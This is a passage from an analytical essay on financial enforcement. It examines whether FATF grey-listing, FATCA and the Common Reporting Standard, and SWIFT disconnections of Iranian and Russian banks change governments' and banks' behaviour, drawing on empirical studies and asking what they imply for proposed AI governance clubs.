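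If a listing hurts a country, the most likely channel is correspondent banking. A bank with no branch in New York usually needs an account with a bank that has one, called its correspondent, to make and receive dollar payments. Suppose the correspondent earns $50,000 a year from such an account and spends $20,000 checking the payments. If a listing raises the cost of checking to $60,000, the correspondent loses money by keeping the account, even if its client has never handled a criminal payment. It could charge more, delay payments or close the account. Bankers call it de-risking when they withdraw from whole countries or lines of business in this way. Small countries are most at risk, because their accounts bring in little revenue to cover the extra checks.

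Market enforcement would avoid the problem that defeated the Kerry Amendment, because no president has to order anyone's exclusion and no government has to explain to an ally why it has cut off the ally's banks. Lawfare's *Criminal Justice & the Rule of Law*, in a review of Morse's 2022 book on the subject, notes that at least 18 American allies have been on the lists, and that the lists spare the United States some of the drawbacks of direct coercion. But this works only if banks react to the lists, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

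### Ten countries or forty-seven

Morse tested the argument with quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements on cross-border bank liabilities, mainly deposits and debt securities, from 2010 to 2015. Her regression compares each country's liabilities in quarters when it was on a list with those in quarters when it was not, adjusting for a time trend and seven other influences, such as inflation, economic growth and public debt. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14 per cent. By comparison, the median country's liabilities fell by about 10 per cent during the 2007–09 recession. Morse also found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

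Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the regression on bank liabilities and found that it covered far fewer countries than Morse had collected data for. A standard regression drops every observation missing even one control. Many countries had gaps in at least one of the seven controls, so the data shrank from 3,288 country-quarters to 656, and the number of listed countries from 47 to 10. They then changed one part of the analysis at a time.

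| Regression | Listed countries | Observations | Coefficient on listing (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model, with controls | 10 | 656 | −0.157 (0.045) |
| Same observations, no controls | 10 | 656 | −0.148 (0.046) |
| All countries, no controls | 47 | 2,680 | −0.029 (0.019) |
| Missing controls filled in by estimation | 37 | 2,500 | 0.047 (0.031) |

Because liabilities are in logarithms, −0.157 means a fall of about 14 per cent and −0.029 a fall of about 3 per cent. The second row shows that the controls made almost no difference among the original ten countries. When the other 37 are added in the third row, most of the effect disappears and the rest is no longer statistically significant. The controls might still matter for those 37, so the last row includes the controls, using estimates for missing values and leaving out eleven countries with too little data. The coefficient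 becomes positive but is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This criticism of the 14 per cent figure is convincing, but it is weaker evidence that listing does no harm. With its standard error, the estimate in the third row is consistent with anything from a fall of about 6 per cent to a rise of about 1 per cent. That range excludes Morse's estimate as an average for all listed countries, but it does not rule out a smaller loss. The original ten may also have suffered real losses, because countries that publish complete statistics could well be more closely tied to international finance than the rest. If so, an average over all 47 would understate the damage to the countries that depend most on foreign banks.

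In later work, the same two researchers addressed another weakness of the original method. Because countries join the lists at different times, the method partly compares newly listed countries with ones already listed, which may still be adjusting. The researchers instead compared each group of newly listed countries with countries that had never been listed, using data from 2000 to 2020. They found no significant change in bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

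These estimates are imprecise because few countries join the lists in any one quarter. For quarterly bank liabilities, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, a range that includes the effect Morse reported. The researchers conclude only that a systematic impact is hard to justify from the data. In some of their simpler regressions, less portfolio money left countries after a listing than before. Some earlier research suggests that a listing can advertise a haven to customers who want lax rules. Such an effect would fit the incentive to hold out, but the positive estimates here are too weak to establish it.

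### Evidence that some countries lose

Nershi tested whether the first blacklist harmed the wider economies of listed countries. Her method, synthetic control, compares each country with a weighted average of similar ones. If the average's income per person closely follows the country's before the listing, any later gap is an estimate of the listing's effect. She estimated that blacklisting lowered income per person in a third of the countries in the sample. But the list appeared shortly before the American recession and the terrorist attacks of 2001, and a small economy that depended on tourism or offshore banking might have diverged from the average for those reasons instead.

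Nershi applied the same method to countries in the news for a major money-laundering case and found no significant economic harm. She also collected cases reported in the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* between 2001 and 2019, and found that neither the share nor the bond prices of the institutions involved fell below what the market's movements would predict. Investors apparently paid little attention to money laundering itself, but FATF's decision to list a country had an effect, at least in some cases. Bank capital is different, because a lender has its own reasons to care whether a borrower can absorb losses. If investors do not punish laundering on their own, compliance with FATF's standards depends much more on the club than compliance with capital standards does.

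The most recent evidence of harm comes from Lagarda and Verastegui, who study the grey list. Banks may start to withdraw while FATF is still evaluating a country, so comparing flows before and after the listing can miss part of the loss. Lagarda and Verastegui try to measure only what changes when FATF publishes its decision. One of their methods uses machine learning to choose among a large set of economic controls, removes the variation in listing and capital flows that these controls predict, and then estimates how the remaining variation in the two is related. Another compares flows in narrow windows immediately before and after publication.

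With the first method, banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and with the second by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, the first range is a fall of $130 million to $260 million. Outflows change by smaller amounts, and less consistently. After a country leaves the list, inflows recover only 40 to 70 per cent of what they lost, which the researchers attribute to the cost of rebuilding relationships with correspondent banks. The losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in countries that are more open to trade and foreign capital.

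That concentration of losses in countries that rely more on outside finance is the best statistical support for the idea that the lists work because countries depend on foreign markets. However, FATF announces several decisions on the same day, so the estimates also pick up anything else that moved capital flows at the time. They also measure only the effect of publication and leave out whatever a country lost during the evaluation, so the total loss from a poor evaluation could be higher.

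Other evidence points the same way but varies considerably. Lagarda and Verastegui cite monthly data from SWIFT, the payment messaging service, in which grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but sent about as many as before. They also cite an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), which found that foreign direct investment fell after grey-listing, with large differences between countries. Kudrle's study of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007, however, found that listing had little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking.

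The new estimates and the failed replication conflict less than they seem to, because Case-Ruchala and Nance mostly measured the stock of bank liabilities, whereas Lagarda and Verastegui measured new money coming in. Suppose a country's cross-border liabilities equal 120 per cent of its quarterly GDP, and a listing cuts inflows by 2 per cent of quarterly GDP. After one quarter the stock is less than 2 per cent smaller than it would have been, which the regression with all 47 countries could easily miss. After a year of such losses the gap would approach 7 per cent, just outside the range consistent with that regression. Taken together, the results are consistent with a moderate loss in some countries that fades over time, but not with a loss of 14 per cent in every listed country.

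### What banks do with the rules

If the average loss is small, one reason may be that banks pay little attention to the lists. Case-Ruchala and Nance conducted seven interviews with people experienced in financial compliance, who said that a large bank screens its clients against dozens or even hundreds of lists from bodies such as the United Nations, the European Union and the US Treasury, and that these often disagree. Banks also buy information about individual clients from specialist firms. One firm advertises profiles of more than five million people and companies, updated daily. A bank that already knows who owns a company, and who those owners do business with, learns little more from a warning about the country where the company is registered.

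Seven interviews, mostly with people at Western institutions, are thin evidence about banking in general. But there is also evidence from a standard questionnaire that the Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen global banks, publishes for assessing a foreign bank before doing business with it. Nine of its 107 questions mention FATF, but none mentions FATF's lists. Banks may still weigh the lists elsewhere, such as in software that scores each country's risk, though employees of firms that supply such software said the lists do not carry special weight.

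Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested conduct more directly in field experiments published in 2014 and 2015. Posing as fictitious clients, they asked firms to help set up anonymous shell companies, whose papers do not reveal their real owners. They designed some clients to arouse suspicion of money laundering or other crime. FATF's standards call for know-your-customer checks in such cases, which require a firm to establish who its client is and who controls that client. A firm complied if it asked for the required identification, and failed if it was willing to go ahead without it.

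Wealthy countries had some of the lowest compliance rates, including 30 per cent in the United States and 52 per cent in Britain, according to figures that Nershi cites. The researchers also varied whether a request mentioned FATF and its rules. Naming FATF while asking for a service that would break its rules made no significant difference to how many firms replied or complied.

These experiments tested checks on individual clients, so they do not measure how banks respond when FATF lists a country. They do weaken one assumption behind market enforcement, that private firms in the financial centres take FATF's standards seriously enough to punish others for breaking them. A firm that will sell an anonymous company to a suspicious stranger cannot be relied on to enforce the standards against others. The results also show that a rating of a country's laws can reveal little about what its firms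 do. Many firms in the United States and Britain, the two centres that did most to spread the standards, ignored them when doing so brought in business.

### A penalty that governments fear

Governments nonetheless act as if a listing would do them serious harm. One official told Sharman that the prospect of being listed focused policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head". States hire consultants to prepare for evaluations. In the Philippines and Thailand, industry groups and policymakers pushed for reform because they feared the lists.

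Case-Ruchala and Nance later described this as a rational myth, a term from sociology for a procedure that organisations accept because it looks technical and sensible, without checking whether it achieves its purpose. On this reading, FATF publishes the lists and governments change their laws to avoid them because they believe a listing would hurt, but neither FATF nor the governments find out whether it would have done much damage.

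The compliance test allows for this, because a government acts on its own estimate of the penalty. Suppose complying costs 25 and a government thinks refusing would cost 40, when it would really cost 5. The government complies, although it would refuse if it knew the true figure. It could find out by letting FATF list it, but a finance minister has little reason to try. If the listing did do harm, the country would lose foreign capital, whereas an unnecessary law costs much less and attracts little blame.

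A myth like this should fade as evidence accumulates. FATF has published lists since 2000, dozens of countries have been on them, and officials can ask their counterparts what happened. The fear may have lasted because listing does harm some countries, as Lagarda and Verastegui's results suggest. It may also have lasted because officials blame listing for losses that would have occurred anyway. A country usually joins the list when its institutions are weak, which deters investors whether or not FATF lists it.

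Selection could also make the lists look less harmful than they are. If governments with a lot to lose reform before FATF can list them, the listed countries will be those with the least to lose, and even an accurate estimate of their losses would understate the threat to other countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance reply that they measured decisions by banks, not by the governments that reform early. This only partly answers the objection, because governments' decisions still determine which countries the banks have to react to. But selection cannot be the whole explanation, because Monaco, which depends on attracting foreign wealth more than almost anywhere else, was on the grey list until October 2026.

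Besides fearing the market's reaction, governments may reform because they fear action by the United States or dislike the embarrassment of being listed. The United States can act against a country's banks on its own, as it did against Nauru, and a listing may look like a sign that it is about to. Simmons also emphasised peer pressure, on the grounds that the United States was unwilling to take on the burden of enforcement. None of the studies of capital flows can separate these motives, because they measure what banks and investors did after a listing, not why governments reformed.

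The threat of exclusion would hardly be believable without market dependence, since a country whose banks did not need New York or London would have little to fear from a warning issued to banks there. But a government may change its laws without suffering exclusion, or even facing a high risk of it, if it cannot rule exclusion out. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that dependence makes governments fear exclusion better than it supports the claim that defiance usually leads to large losses. Proposals to copy FATF's lists for AI would need a comparable fear, and a new club could not assume that governments would already feel it.

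Fear of being listed also gives a government the most reason to change what FATF's assessors are likely to check. When assessors looked mainly at statutes, passing a new law was often enough. In the evaluations that began in 2025, they look for more evidence of results, such as investigations and convictions. These take more effort than passing a law, so a threat strong enough to get a law passed may be too weak to change what banks and prosecutors do.

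## Tax information exchange: what changed when checking became automatic

FATF's assessors visit a country about once a decade. Tax authorities once had an even weaker check on bank accounts in tax havens. They relied on exchange of information on request, which achieved little because an authority had to suspect a particular taxpayer before it could ask, and many countries had no treaty with the havens (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026, *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*). By 2018, most of the same havens were sending foreign tax authorities a list of account holders every year. The havens and the main financial centres had changed little, but the method of checking and the penalty for banks that refused were new. Tax is therefore a good test of what monitoring and penalties can do when centrality and market access stay roughly constant.

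### Report, or lose 30 per cent

The change began with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in March 2010 after leaks and whistleblowers had exposed how widely Americans hid money abroad. The Act offers each foreign bank an agreement with the US Treasury, on terms set out in the U.S. Code's *Withholdable payments to foreign financial institutions* (2011). A bank that signs must identify accounts belonging to US persons and report them to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). If a bank does not sign, anyone in the United States who pays it certain kinds of American income, such as interest, must first deduct 30 per cent as tax. The payer needs no evidence that the bank is hiding anyone, because American payers must withhold whenever they cannot document a foreign recipient's status under the Act, according to the IRS's *FATCA information for U.S. financial institutions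 and entities*.

A bank that receives $10 million a year in such payments would lose $3 million by refusing. The deduction applies to the whole payment, so it can easily exceed the bank's profit. If the bank pays depositors $9 million in interest on the money it invested to earn that income, a profit of $1 million becomes a loss of $2 million. Few banks earn enough from secretive American clients to make refusing worthwhile.

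The Kerry Amendment had threatened a far more severe penalty, but a president had to decide to impose it. FATCA's penalty is smaller, rises with the bank's American income and needs no political decision. In the compliance test, p is therefore close to 1 for a bank that openly refuses, but much lower for a bank that signs and then leaves clients out of its reports, because no payer in New York would notice. Almost all financial institutions agreed to report, according to Boas and colleagues.

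Governments soon acted to protect their banks. A bank in a country with strict secrecy laws could face the American deduction if it didn't disclose its clients' names and prosecution at home if it did. In February 2012 five EU countries said in a joint statement with the United States that they would exchange the information automatically, and formal agreements followed. In the most common type, banks report to their own tax authority, which forwards the data to the IRS, and banks that register and follow the agreement escape the deduction. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, counts 113 countries with agreements. The United States used FATCA to threaten individual banks, which led their governments to act, whereas FATF lists a country and leaves private banks to react.

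### The Common Reporting Standard

Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. The G20 group of large economies endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, and the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) in 2014. Under the CRS, a bank identifies its non-resident clients and reports their balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to its own tax authority, which sends the data each year to the country where the client lives. If the client is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank must also identify the people who control it. Governments sign one multilateral agreement instead of negotiating a separate treaty with every partner. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and Switzerland and most other countries joined in 2018.

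By December 2025, 116 jurisdictions had begun exchanging information automatically and another 13 had promised to do so by 2028, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). In 2024 the exchanges covered 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion. In 2019 they covered 84 million accounts holding €10 trillion, according to OECD figures quoted in the Tax Justice Network's *It's got to be automatic* (2020). The number of accounts has doubled but their total value has risen by less than a third, which suggests most of the additional accounts are small.

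The CRS has no equivalent of the 30 per cent deduction. It relies partly on reciprocity. A country receives data only if it can collect and send them, which gives governments that tax their residents' foreign income an incentive to take part. In 2024, participating developing countries sent information on accounts worth €440 billion and received information on €2.7 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026). But reciprocity also keeps out some poor countries that could use the data but lack the systems to supply their own.

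A haven with no income tax has little use for such data, so reciprocity cannot explain why havens joined. During the financial crisis of 2008–09, G20 governments had already forced them to sign treaties for exchange on request. The havens' banks had also built reporting systems for FATCA that they could extend to other clients. It is hard to tell how much each mattered. FATCA probably made the CRS cheaper to adopt, in which case some of the standard's success depended on FATCA's penalty, which the CRS lacks.

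The Global Forum, a body of more than 170 jurisdictions, reviews how well countries apply the CRS. It found that 97 per cent of the 118 jurisdictions it had assessed had laws fully or substantially in line with the standard. It also rated how 108 jurisdictions applied the standard in practice, and judged 68 to be "on track", 19 partially compliant and 21 non-compliant. As with FATF's ratings, many more countries had adequate laws than applied them well.

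### Where the deposits went

Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that after countries passed laws implementing the standard, deposits in havens such as Switzerland, Hong Kong and Jersey fell by 11.5 per cent relative to deposits elsewhere. The fall was about $45 billion, according to the Norwegian School of Economics' summary, *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2021). The researchers used quarterly data on deposits that residents of EU and OECD countries held abroad between late 2014 and September 2017. Because countries passed the laws on different dates, they could compare deposits in havens with deposits elsewhere before and after each law. They also adjusted for lasting differences between pairs of countries and for anything that affected all the residents of one country in the same quarter.

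A fall in deposits may not mean less evasion, because owners might have brought the money home, bought property with it or moved it to another haven. The figures also show only the immediate owner of an account. If a German holds a Swiss account through a Panamanian company, the deposit counts as Panamanian.

Clearer evidence comes from Denmark, where Boas and colleagues matched about 650,000 reports a year from foreign banks to Danish records of income, wealth and international transfers. To measure how much money came home, they compared transfers Danes received from their own accounts in havens with transfers, such as wages and fees, from other people's accounts there. The two moved together from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150 per cent relative to the others. More than half of the effect came from the richest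 0.1 per cent of taxpayers. People who brought money home also paid more tax in later years, which suggests they had been hiding it.

The number of Danes who declared foreign financial income tripled, although most of the new declarations concerned small accounts. The researchers also worked with the tax authority on random audits of people who had declared less foreign income than their banks had reported. They then estimated what would have happened to hidden wealth without automatic exchange:

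| What happened to the wealth | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | 40% |
| Owners began to declare it | 20% |
| Owners still hid it, but an audit could now find it | 10% |
| It remained out of the tax authority's sight | 30% |

On these figures, automatic exchange reduced Denmark's offshore tax gap (the tax lost on hidden foreign wealth) by about 70 per cent. But the third group had not yet paid, and its share of the reduction depends on audits that the authority may not carry out.

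The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore evasion fell by about two-thirds worldwide over ten years. Parrinello's account shows that this estimate draws on the Danish results, so it does not independently confirm them. Denmark also has a well-funded tax authority, and poorer countries may make less use of the same reports. Studies published in 2026 on France, South Africa and Colombia nonetheless found large improvements in compliance.

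It is uncertain how much offshore wealth the reports cover. Boas, Collin and colleagues estimate in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy* that they cover between 38 and 93 per cent for the countries with the most detailed data. Parrinello finds that wealth reported from havens is about 40 per cent below estimates of what foreigners hold there.

### Banks pay for the checking

Under automatic exchange, banks rather than tax authorities identify the clients and compile the reports, at their own expense. In a 2018 draft of their study, Casi and colleagues cite estimates of start-up costs as high as $800 million for a single financial institution, while the British tax authority expected to spend about $2 million on its computer system. The British figure leaves out the staff who must use the data, but the difference still shows how far the cost of monitoring moved from the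 state to the banks. Proposals for cloud providers to check their customers would similarly move the cost to the providers.

In return, governments gave up some control over the quality of the data. In the Danish audits, about a fifth of the people who appeared to have declared too little had in fact complied. Foreign banks had reported wrong amounts or currencies, income that clients had never earned, and clients who did not live in Denmark. Even with automatic reporting, investigators still had to separate these errors from real evasion.

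Banks also failed to send some reports. To estimate how many, the researchers found 20,383 people who had moved money to or from their own foreign accounts in both 2019 and 2020, and so must have had one at the end of 2019. They could match only 48 per cent of these people to a bank report. Some reports had arrived but did not identify the taxpayer clearly enough. Denmark could match only 68 per cent of all the reports it received. If the same rate applied to this group, banks had sent no report for (68 − 48) / 68, or about 30 per cent, of them. The missing accounts held an estimated 17 per cent of the group's foreign wealth. People who make regular transfers may differ from other account holders, so these figures may not apply to everyone.

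Danes failed to declare at least 16 per cent of the income foreign banks reported. An earlier Danish study put the figure below 1 per cent for income reported by domestic institutions. Denmark can audit and fine a Danish bank, but it cannot easily do either to a bank in Singapore, and Singapore's government gains no tax from auditing or fining banks on Denmark's behalf. Enforcement in the haven seems to make a large difference. Parrinello cites a 2023 study by Alstadsæter and colleagues in which strong enforcement increased the return of money by up to 73 per cent, while weak enforcement had no detectable effect. Havens that enforce strictly may differ in other ways, but this comparison comes closest to showing the effect of monitoring under a single standard.

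It also matters which firm has to report. Bomare and Collin, in *When Bankers Become Informants*, examined leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. The rules exempted the bank from reporting 81 per cent of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries. Investment funds, trust companies and other small firms had to report much of it instead. Clients controlled some of these firms, so the person who might be evading tax was in effect writing the report. A large international bank has more to lose from a scandal, and Parrinello recommends making banks report all the accounts they hold.

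### Money outside the standard

Some money moved into assets that the CRS did not cover. Parrinello reports that about 9 per cent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or $45 billion, went into British property. Other account holders bought foreign citizenship, which let them give their bank a false country of residence. Langenmayr and Zyska report in *Escaping the Exchange of Information* that after a country began to sell passports, deposits in havens under its residents' names rose by about half.

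Governments have begun to extend automatic exchange to assets it did not previously cover. By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to exchanging data on crypto-assets and 26 to exchanging data on property. In November the Swiss government approved 57 partner jurisdictions for crypto-asset exchanges from 2028 (Faridi 2026, *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting*). Switzerland will send data only to partners that express interest and meet the OECD's standards.

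The United States is the largest gap in participation, as the only major financial centre outside the CRS. The Treasury offered early on to share information with FATCA partners, but those partners receive much less than they send. American institutions do not have to report account balances or identify the people behind foreign shell companies. Experiments by Findley and his colleagues had also shown that some American firms were willing to set up anonymous companies for suspicious strangers.

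Casi and colleagues found that after the CRS took effect, foreign deposits in the United States rose by about 11 per cent relative to those in other non-haven countries. NHH puts the increase at about $55 billion. The data cannot show whether this was the money that had left the havens. The Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates in December 2015, weeks before the first CRS countries started collecting data, so some depositors may have moved money to the United States for better returns. The timing is consistent with depositors seeking secrecy, but less than three years of deposits in one country is too little evidence to establish that motive.

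Even if all $55 billion was moved to avoid the CRS, it was small compared with the trillions that banks now report. In Denmark, owners brought home or began to declare about 60 per cent of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The Danish calculation starts from wealth reported under the CRS, so it could miss an account that moved directly from Switzerland to the United States. But the researchers' total for hidden wealth was close to a separate estimate based on 2007 data, so there is no sign that a large sum is missing.

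The United States has little reason to join. It already learns about its own taxpayers' foreign accounts through FATCA, and full reporting could drive away some of its banks' foreign clients. Staying outside also lets it attract depositors who want the secrecy that other centres have given up. A small haven that stayed outside would risk losing access to larger markets. Other governments cannot easily threaten the United States with that loss, because their own banks depend on the American payment system.

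## SWIFT: cutting countries off from a payment network

Besides the American payment system, international banking relies on SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication), a cooperative near Brussels that banks own jointly. Banks usually send the instructions for payments abroad through SWIFT, which carries more than 53 million messages on an average day but does not move any money. Governments have used it to watch payments and to cut off banks in Iran and Russia. Exclusion can do a country serious harm without getting it to follow a rule.

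### Messages and settlement

Suppose a Turkish importer owes a Brazilian exporter $1 million. The importer's bank sends a SWIFT message to its correspondent bank in New York. The correspondent deducts the money from the Turkish bank's account and sends it through a dollar clearing system to the Brazilian bank's correspondent. The payment settles only when the banks in New York change their account balances.

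A bank cut off from SWIFT may still have dollars in New York, but it has to send its instructions by slower and less secure means, which its correspondent bank may not accept. If it loses dollar clearing instead, no American bank will carry out its instructions, even if it can still send them over SWIFT. The United States regulates the clearing banks in New York, while SWIFT must follow Belgian and EU law. The central banks of the Group of Ten countries, led by Belgium's, oversee SWIFT. Since 2012 they have shared information with a wider forum that includes the central banks of China and Russia.

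Banks adopted SWIFT partly because they did not want to depend on a competitor. Until the 1970s they sent payment instructions by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, then developed its own messaging system and hoped to sell it to other banks. According to Farrell and Newman, this alarmed European banks and the bank's American rivals, and a group of them founded SWIFT in 1973. They based it in Belgium to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

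Each new member made the network more useful to the others. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, the European Commission concluded in 1997 that SWIFT had a monopoly, and SWIFT agreed to open its membership. By about 2000 nearly all major financial institutions used it. The founders had avoided depending on one American bank, but their cooperative became a hub that governments could use.

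### Reading the messages

FATF asked SWIFT for access to its records in 1992, to trace illicit money. SWIFT refused, saying that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks. It resisted similar requests until the attacks of September 2001, after which the US Treasury served it with subpoenas. The United States had no authority over the company's headquarters, but SWIFT kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia.

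The Treasury secretly searched the records for several years to find people who financed terrorism. The searches exposed its targets' transfers but did not disconnect any bank. When European politicians later objected on civil liberties grounds, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner defended the programme. Farrell and Newman report that most of the EU's leaders quietly approved, as long as the United States shared what it found. Such surveillance also gives banks little reason to leave a hub, because they can still make payments.

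### Iran loses access twice

Earlier financial sanctions mostly left payment networks alone. In the 1980s, for example, several governments restricted investment in South Africa, but Britain and Germany, the largest investors there, imposed no binding restrictions. *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) cites an estimate that the sanctions cost South Africa less than 0.25 per cent of its annual output. Excluding a country from a shared network does not require every investor's government to take part. From 2004, human rights groups urged SWIFT to disconnect banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers, but SWIFT refused because no EU law required it to.

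Iran was the first country whose banks SWIFT disconnected under such a law. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, an American campaign group led by former diplomats, accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. According to *SWIFT Sanctions* (Dubowitz, 2018), a US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT the next month, and Congress passed a law that year allowing the president to penalise anyone who provided messaging services to Iran's central bank. In March the EU, which had legal authority over SWIFT, barred it from serving Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted without American pressure, or that the United States could easily have acted against united European opposition.

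Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other institutions in Iran used SWIFT in 2010. The ban shut out the central bank and other major institutions. The damage it did is hard to separate from that of the other sanctions on Iran at the time. Iran's foreign minister made ending the ban a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the agreement of July 2015 provided for its end. In January 2016 the EU removed many of the banks from its sanctions list, and SWIFT reconnected them.

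In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. The United States threatened to sanction SWIFT if it went on serving Iranian banks. European governments opposed this, and EU law no longer required SWIFT to exclude the banks it had reconnected. SWIFT nonetheless suspended some Iranian banks in November. It said this was to protect the stability of the financial system, but Farrell and Newman attribute the decision to the American threat. Banque de France's *SWIFT, a key player at the heart of financial transactions* lists maintenance, security or resilience, a legal obligation, and a breach of contract as grounds for suspending a client, but not a threat from a foreign government.

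SWIFT is a Belgian company, so the EU had legal authority over it, but the United States got what it wanted. Many of the banks that own SWIFT also do business in the United States, which makes American sanctions dangerous for SWIFT. Heiko Maas, Germany's foreign minister, responded by calling for European payment channels that the United States could not control. Farrell and Newman were unsure whether the EU could build them. Drezner noted that the renewed American sanctions had won no concessions from Iran by 2020.

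### Selected Russian banks

Western governments first threatened to disconnect Russia in 2014, but did not act until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Two days into the invasion, the EU, the United States, Britain and Canada said they would remove certain Russian banks. The EU's decision of 1 March named seven, including VTB and Promsvyazbank, and gave SWIFT until 12 March to disconnect them, according to Nance, writing for an association of sanctions specialists. The decision also covered the banks' majority-owned subsidiaries in Russia. In this case the EU had legal authority and used it willingly, and the United States agreed.

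The named banks lost their usual means of sending and receiving payment instructions abroad. Other Russian banks kept theirs, so companies could still send some payments through them. The EU added more banks to the list in June 2022 and again in 2025. In July 2025 it also prohibited European firms from doing any business with the listed banks. A messaging ban alone doesn't stop two banks from dealing with each other, because they can exchange instructions in another way. The wider prohibition stops firms under EU law from doing this, but it doesn't stop a bank in China or India.

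Russia started building its own messaging system, the System for Transfer of Financial Messages, after the 2014 threat, according to *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT достигла исторического минимума* (2026) by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The agency also attributes China's payment system to that threat, although China had its own reasons to promote the yuan. Russia had eight years to prepare between the threat and the disconnection.

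### Exclusion and conditional access

Disconnecting a bank makes trade slower and more expensive, so it can punish an enemy even if the enemy never changes its policy. To bind an outsider to a rule, however, a club has to restore access once the outsider complies. FATF's grey list and FATCA meet this condition, because countries that comply can get off the list and banks that comply can avoid the deduction.

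In the original example of the compliance test, complying costs the outsider 25 and exclusion costs it 80. If the club has already excluded the outsider, complying is worthwhile only if r × 80 is greater than 25, where r is the chance that complying would restore its access. That means r must be above about 0.31. An outsider that expects to remain excluded whatever it does has no reason to comply, however large its loss from exclusion.

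Between 2012 and 2016 Iran had some reason to think r was high, and the EU did restore access after the agreement. In 2018 Iran lost access again while keeping to the agreement, which gave it and other governments reason to trust future promises less. For Russian banks, r is close to zero for a different reason. The EU disconnected them because of the war, so a bank cannot regain access by improving its own conduct. Only the Russian government could meet the EU's political demands, and it may value the war more than the banks' access.

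A hub can also spread a rule without excluding anyone. In 2006 and 2007 SWIFT changed its message formats so that banks could include more information about the customer making a payment, as a FATF standard required. The change lowered the cost of compliance (C in the compliance test) for banks in both member and non-member countries, and left the penalty unchanged. But the new formats did not guarantee that banks would enter accurate information.

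### How far the alternatives have grown

The largest alternative is China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which clears and settles payments in yuan, so it is more like dollar clearing than like SWIFT. A bank can send an instruction through SWIFT for a payment that settles in CIPS, so CIPS can grow without reducing traffic on SWIFT.

Zhou's *Cross-border payment system gains more ground on surging global demand* (2026) reports that CIPS had 193 direct and 1,573 indirect participants by the end of 2025. FXC Intelligence (2026), a firm that tracks cross-border payments, reports that CIPS handled a record daily average of 920.5 billion yuan ($133.5 billion) in March 2026, up 20 per cent in a year. The average later fell to 674 billion yuan. The March average came from about 36,000 transactions a day, or roughly $3.7 million each. That count is not directly comparable with SWIFT's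 53 million messages, because one payment can involve several messages and many SWIFT messages are not payments. SWIFT's *A year of shared progress* (2025) reports double-digit traffic growth for 2025, three years after the first Russian disconnections.

Currency shares also depend on what the figures count:

| Measure | Dollar | Yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Value of payments sent through SWIFT, October 2026 | 51.3% | 2.95% |
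| Currency trades with this currency on one side, 2025 | 89.2% | 8.8% |
| Official foreign exchange reserves, second quarter of 2026 | 56.7% | – |

The payment shares come from SWIFT data reported by RIA Novosti, and they leave out payments that bypass SWIFT's network. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports that Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, put the yuan's share at 6 to 7 per cent when CIPS and banks' internal networks are included. That is about twice the share in SWIFT's data, but far below the dollar's.

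Payments in other currencies that leave SWIFT can also make the dollar look stronger, because its share of the remaining traffic rises. The dollar's share was 46.71 per cent in October 2025, according to TASS's *Dollar's share in international settlements in October down to February 2024 lows* (2025), and rose by nearly five percentage points over the following year. Departures alone could explain this only if about 9 per cent of all payments by value had left SWIFT within the year, roughly three times the yuan's entire share. Most of the increase must have another cause, such as exchange rates or a change in who was paying whom.

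The trading figures in the table come from a Bank for International Settlements survey, summarised in CLS's *Global currency makeup*. The yuan figure covers only yuan traded outside mainland China, and it has more than doubled since 2019. But the dollar's 89.2 per cent is higher than the roughly 85 per cent Simmons gave for around 2000, before any of these disconnections.

The dollar's share of reserves fell from 57.18 to 56.70 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold*, 2026). *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) argues that such small movements matter little because governments are moving dollars from central banks to state banks and pension funds, whose holdings the reserve figures do not count. Central banks' plans point to a larger shift. *For the First Time,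 Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars* (Mann, 2026) reports a survey of 90 central banks and wealth funds in which, for the first time, more planned to reduce their dollar holdings over the next decade than to increase them. These institutions may have reasons other than sanctions, and they have not yet carried out their plans.

### Does frequent use weaken the hub?

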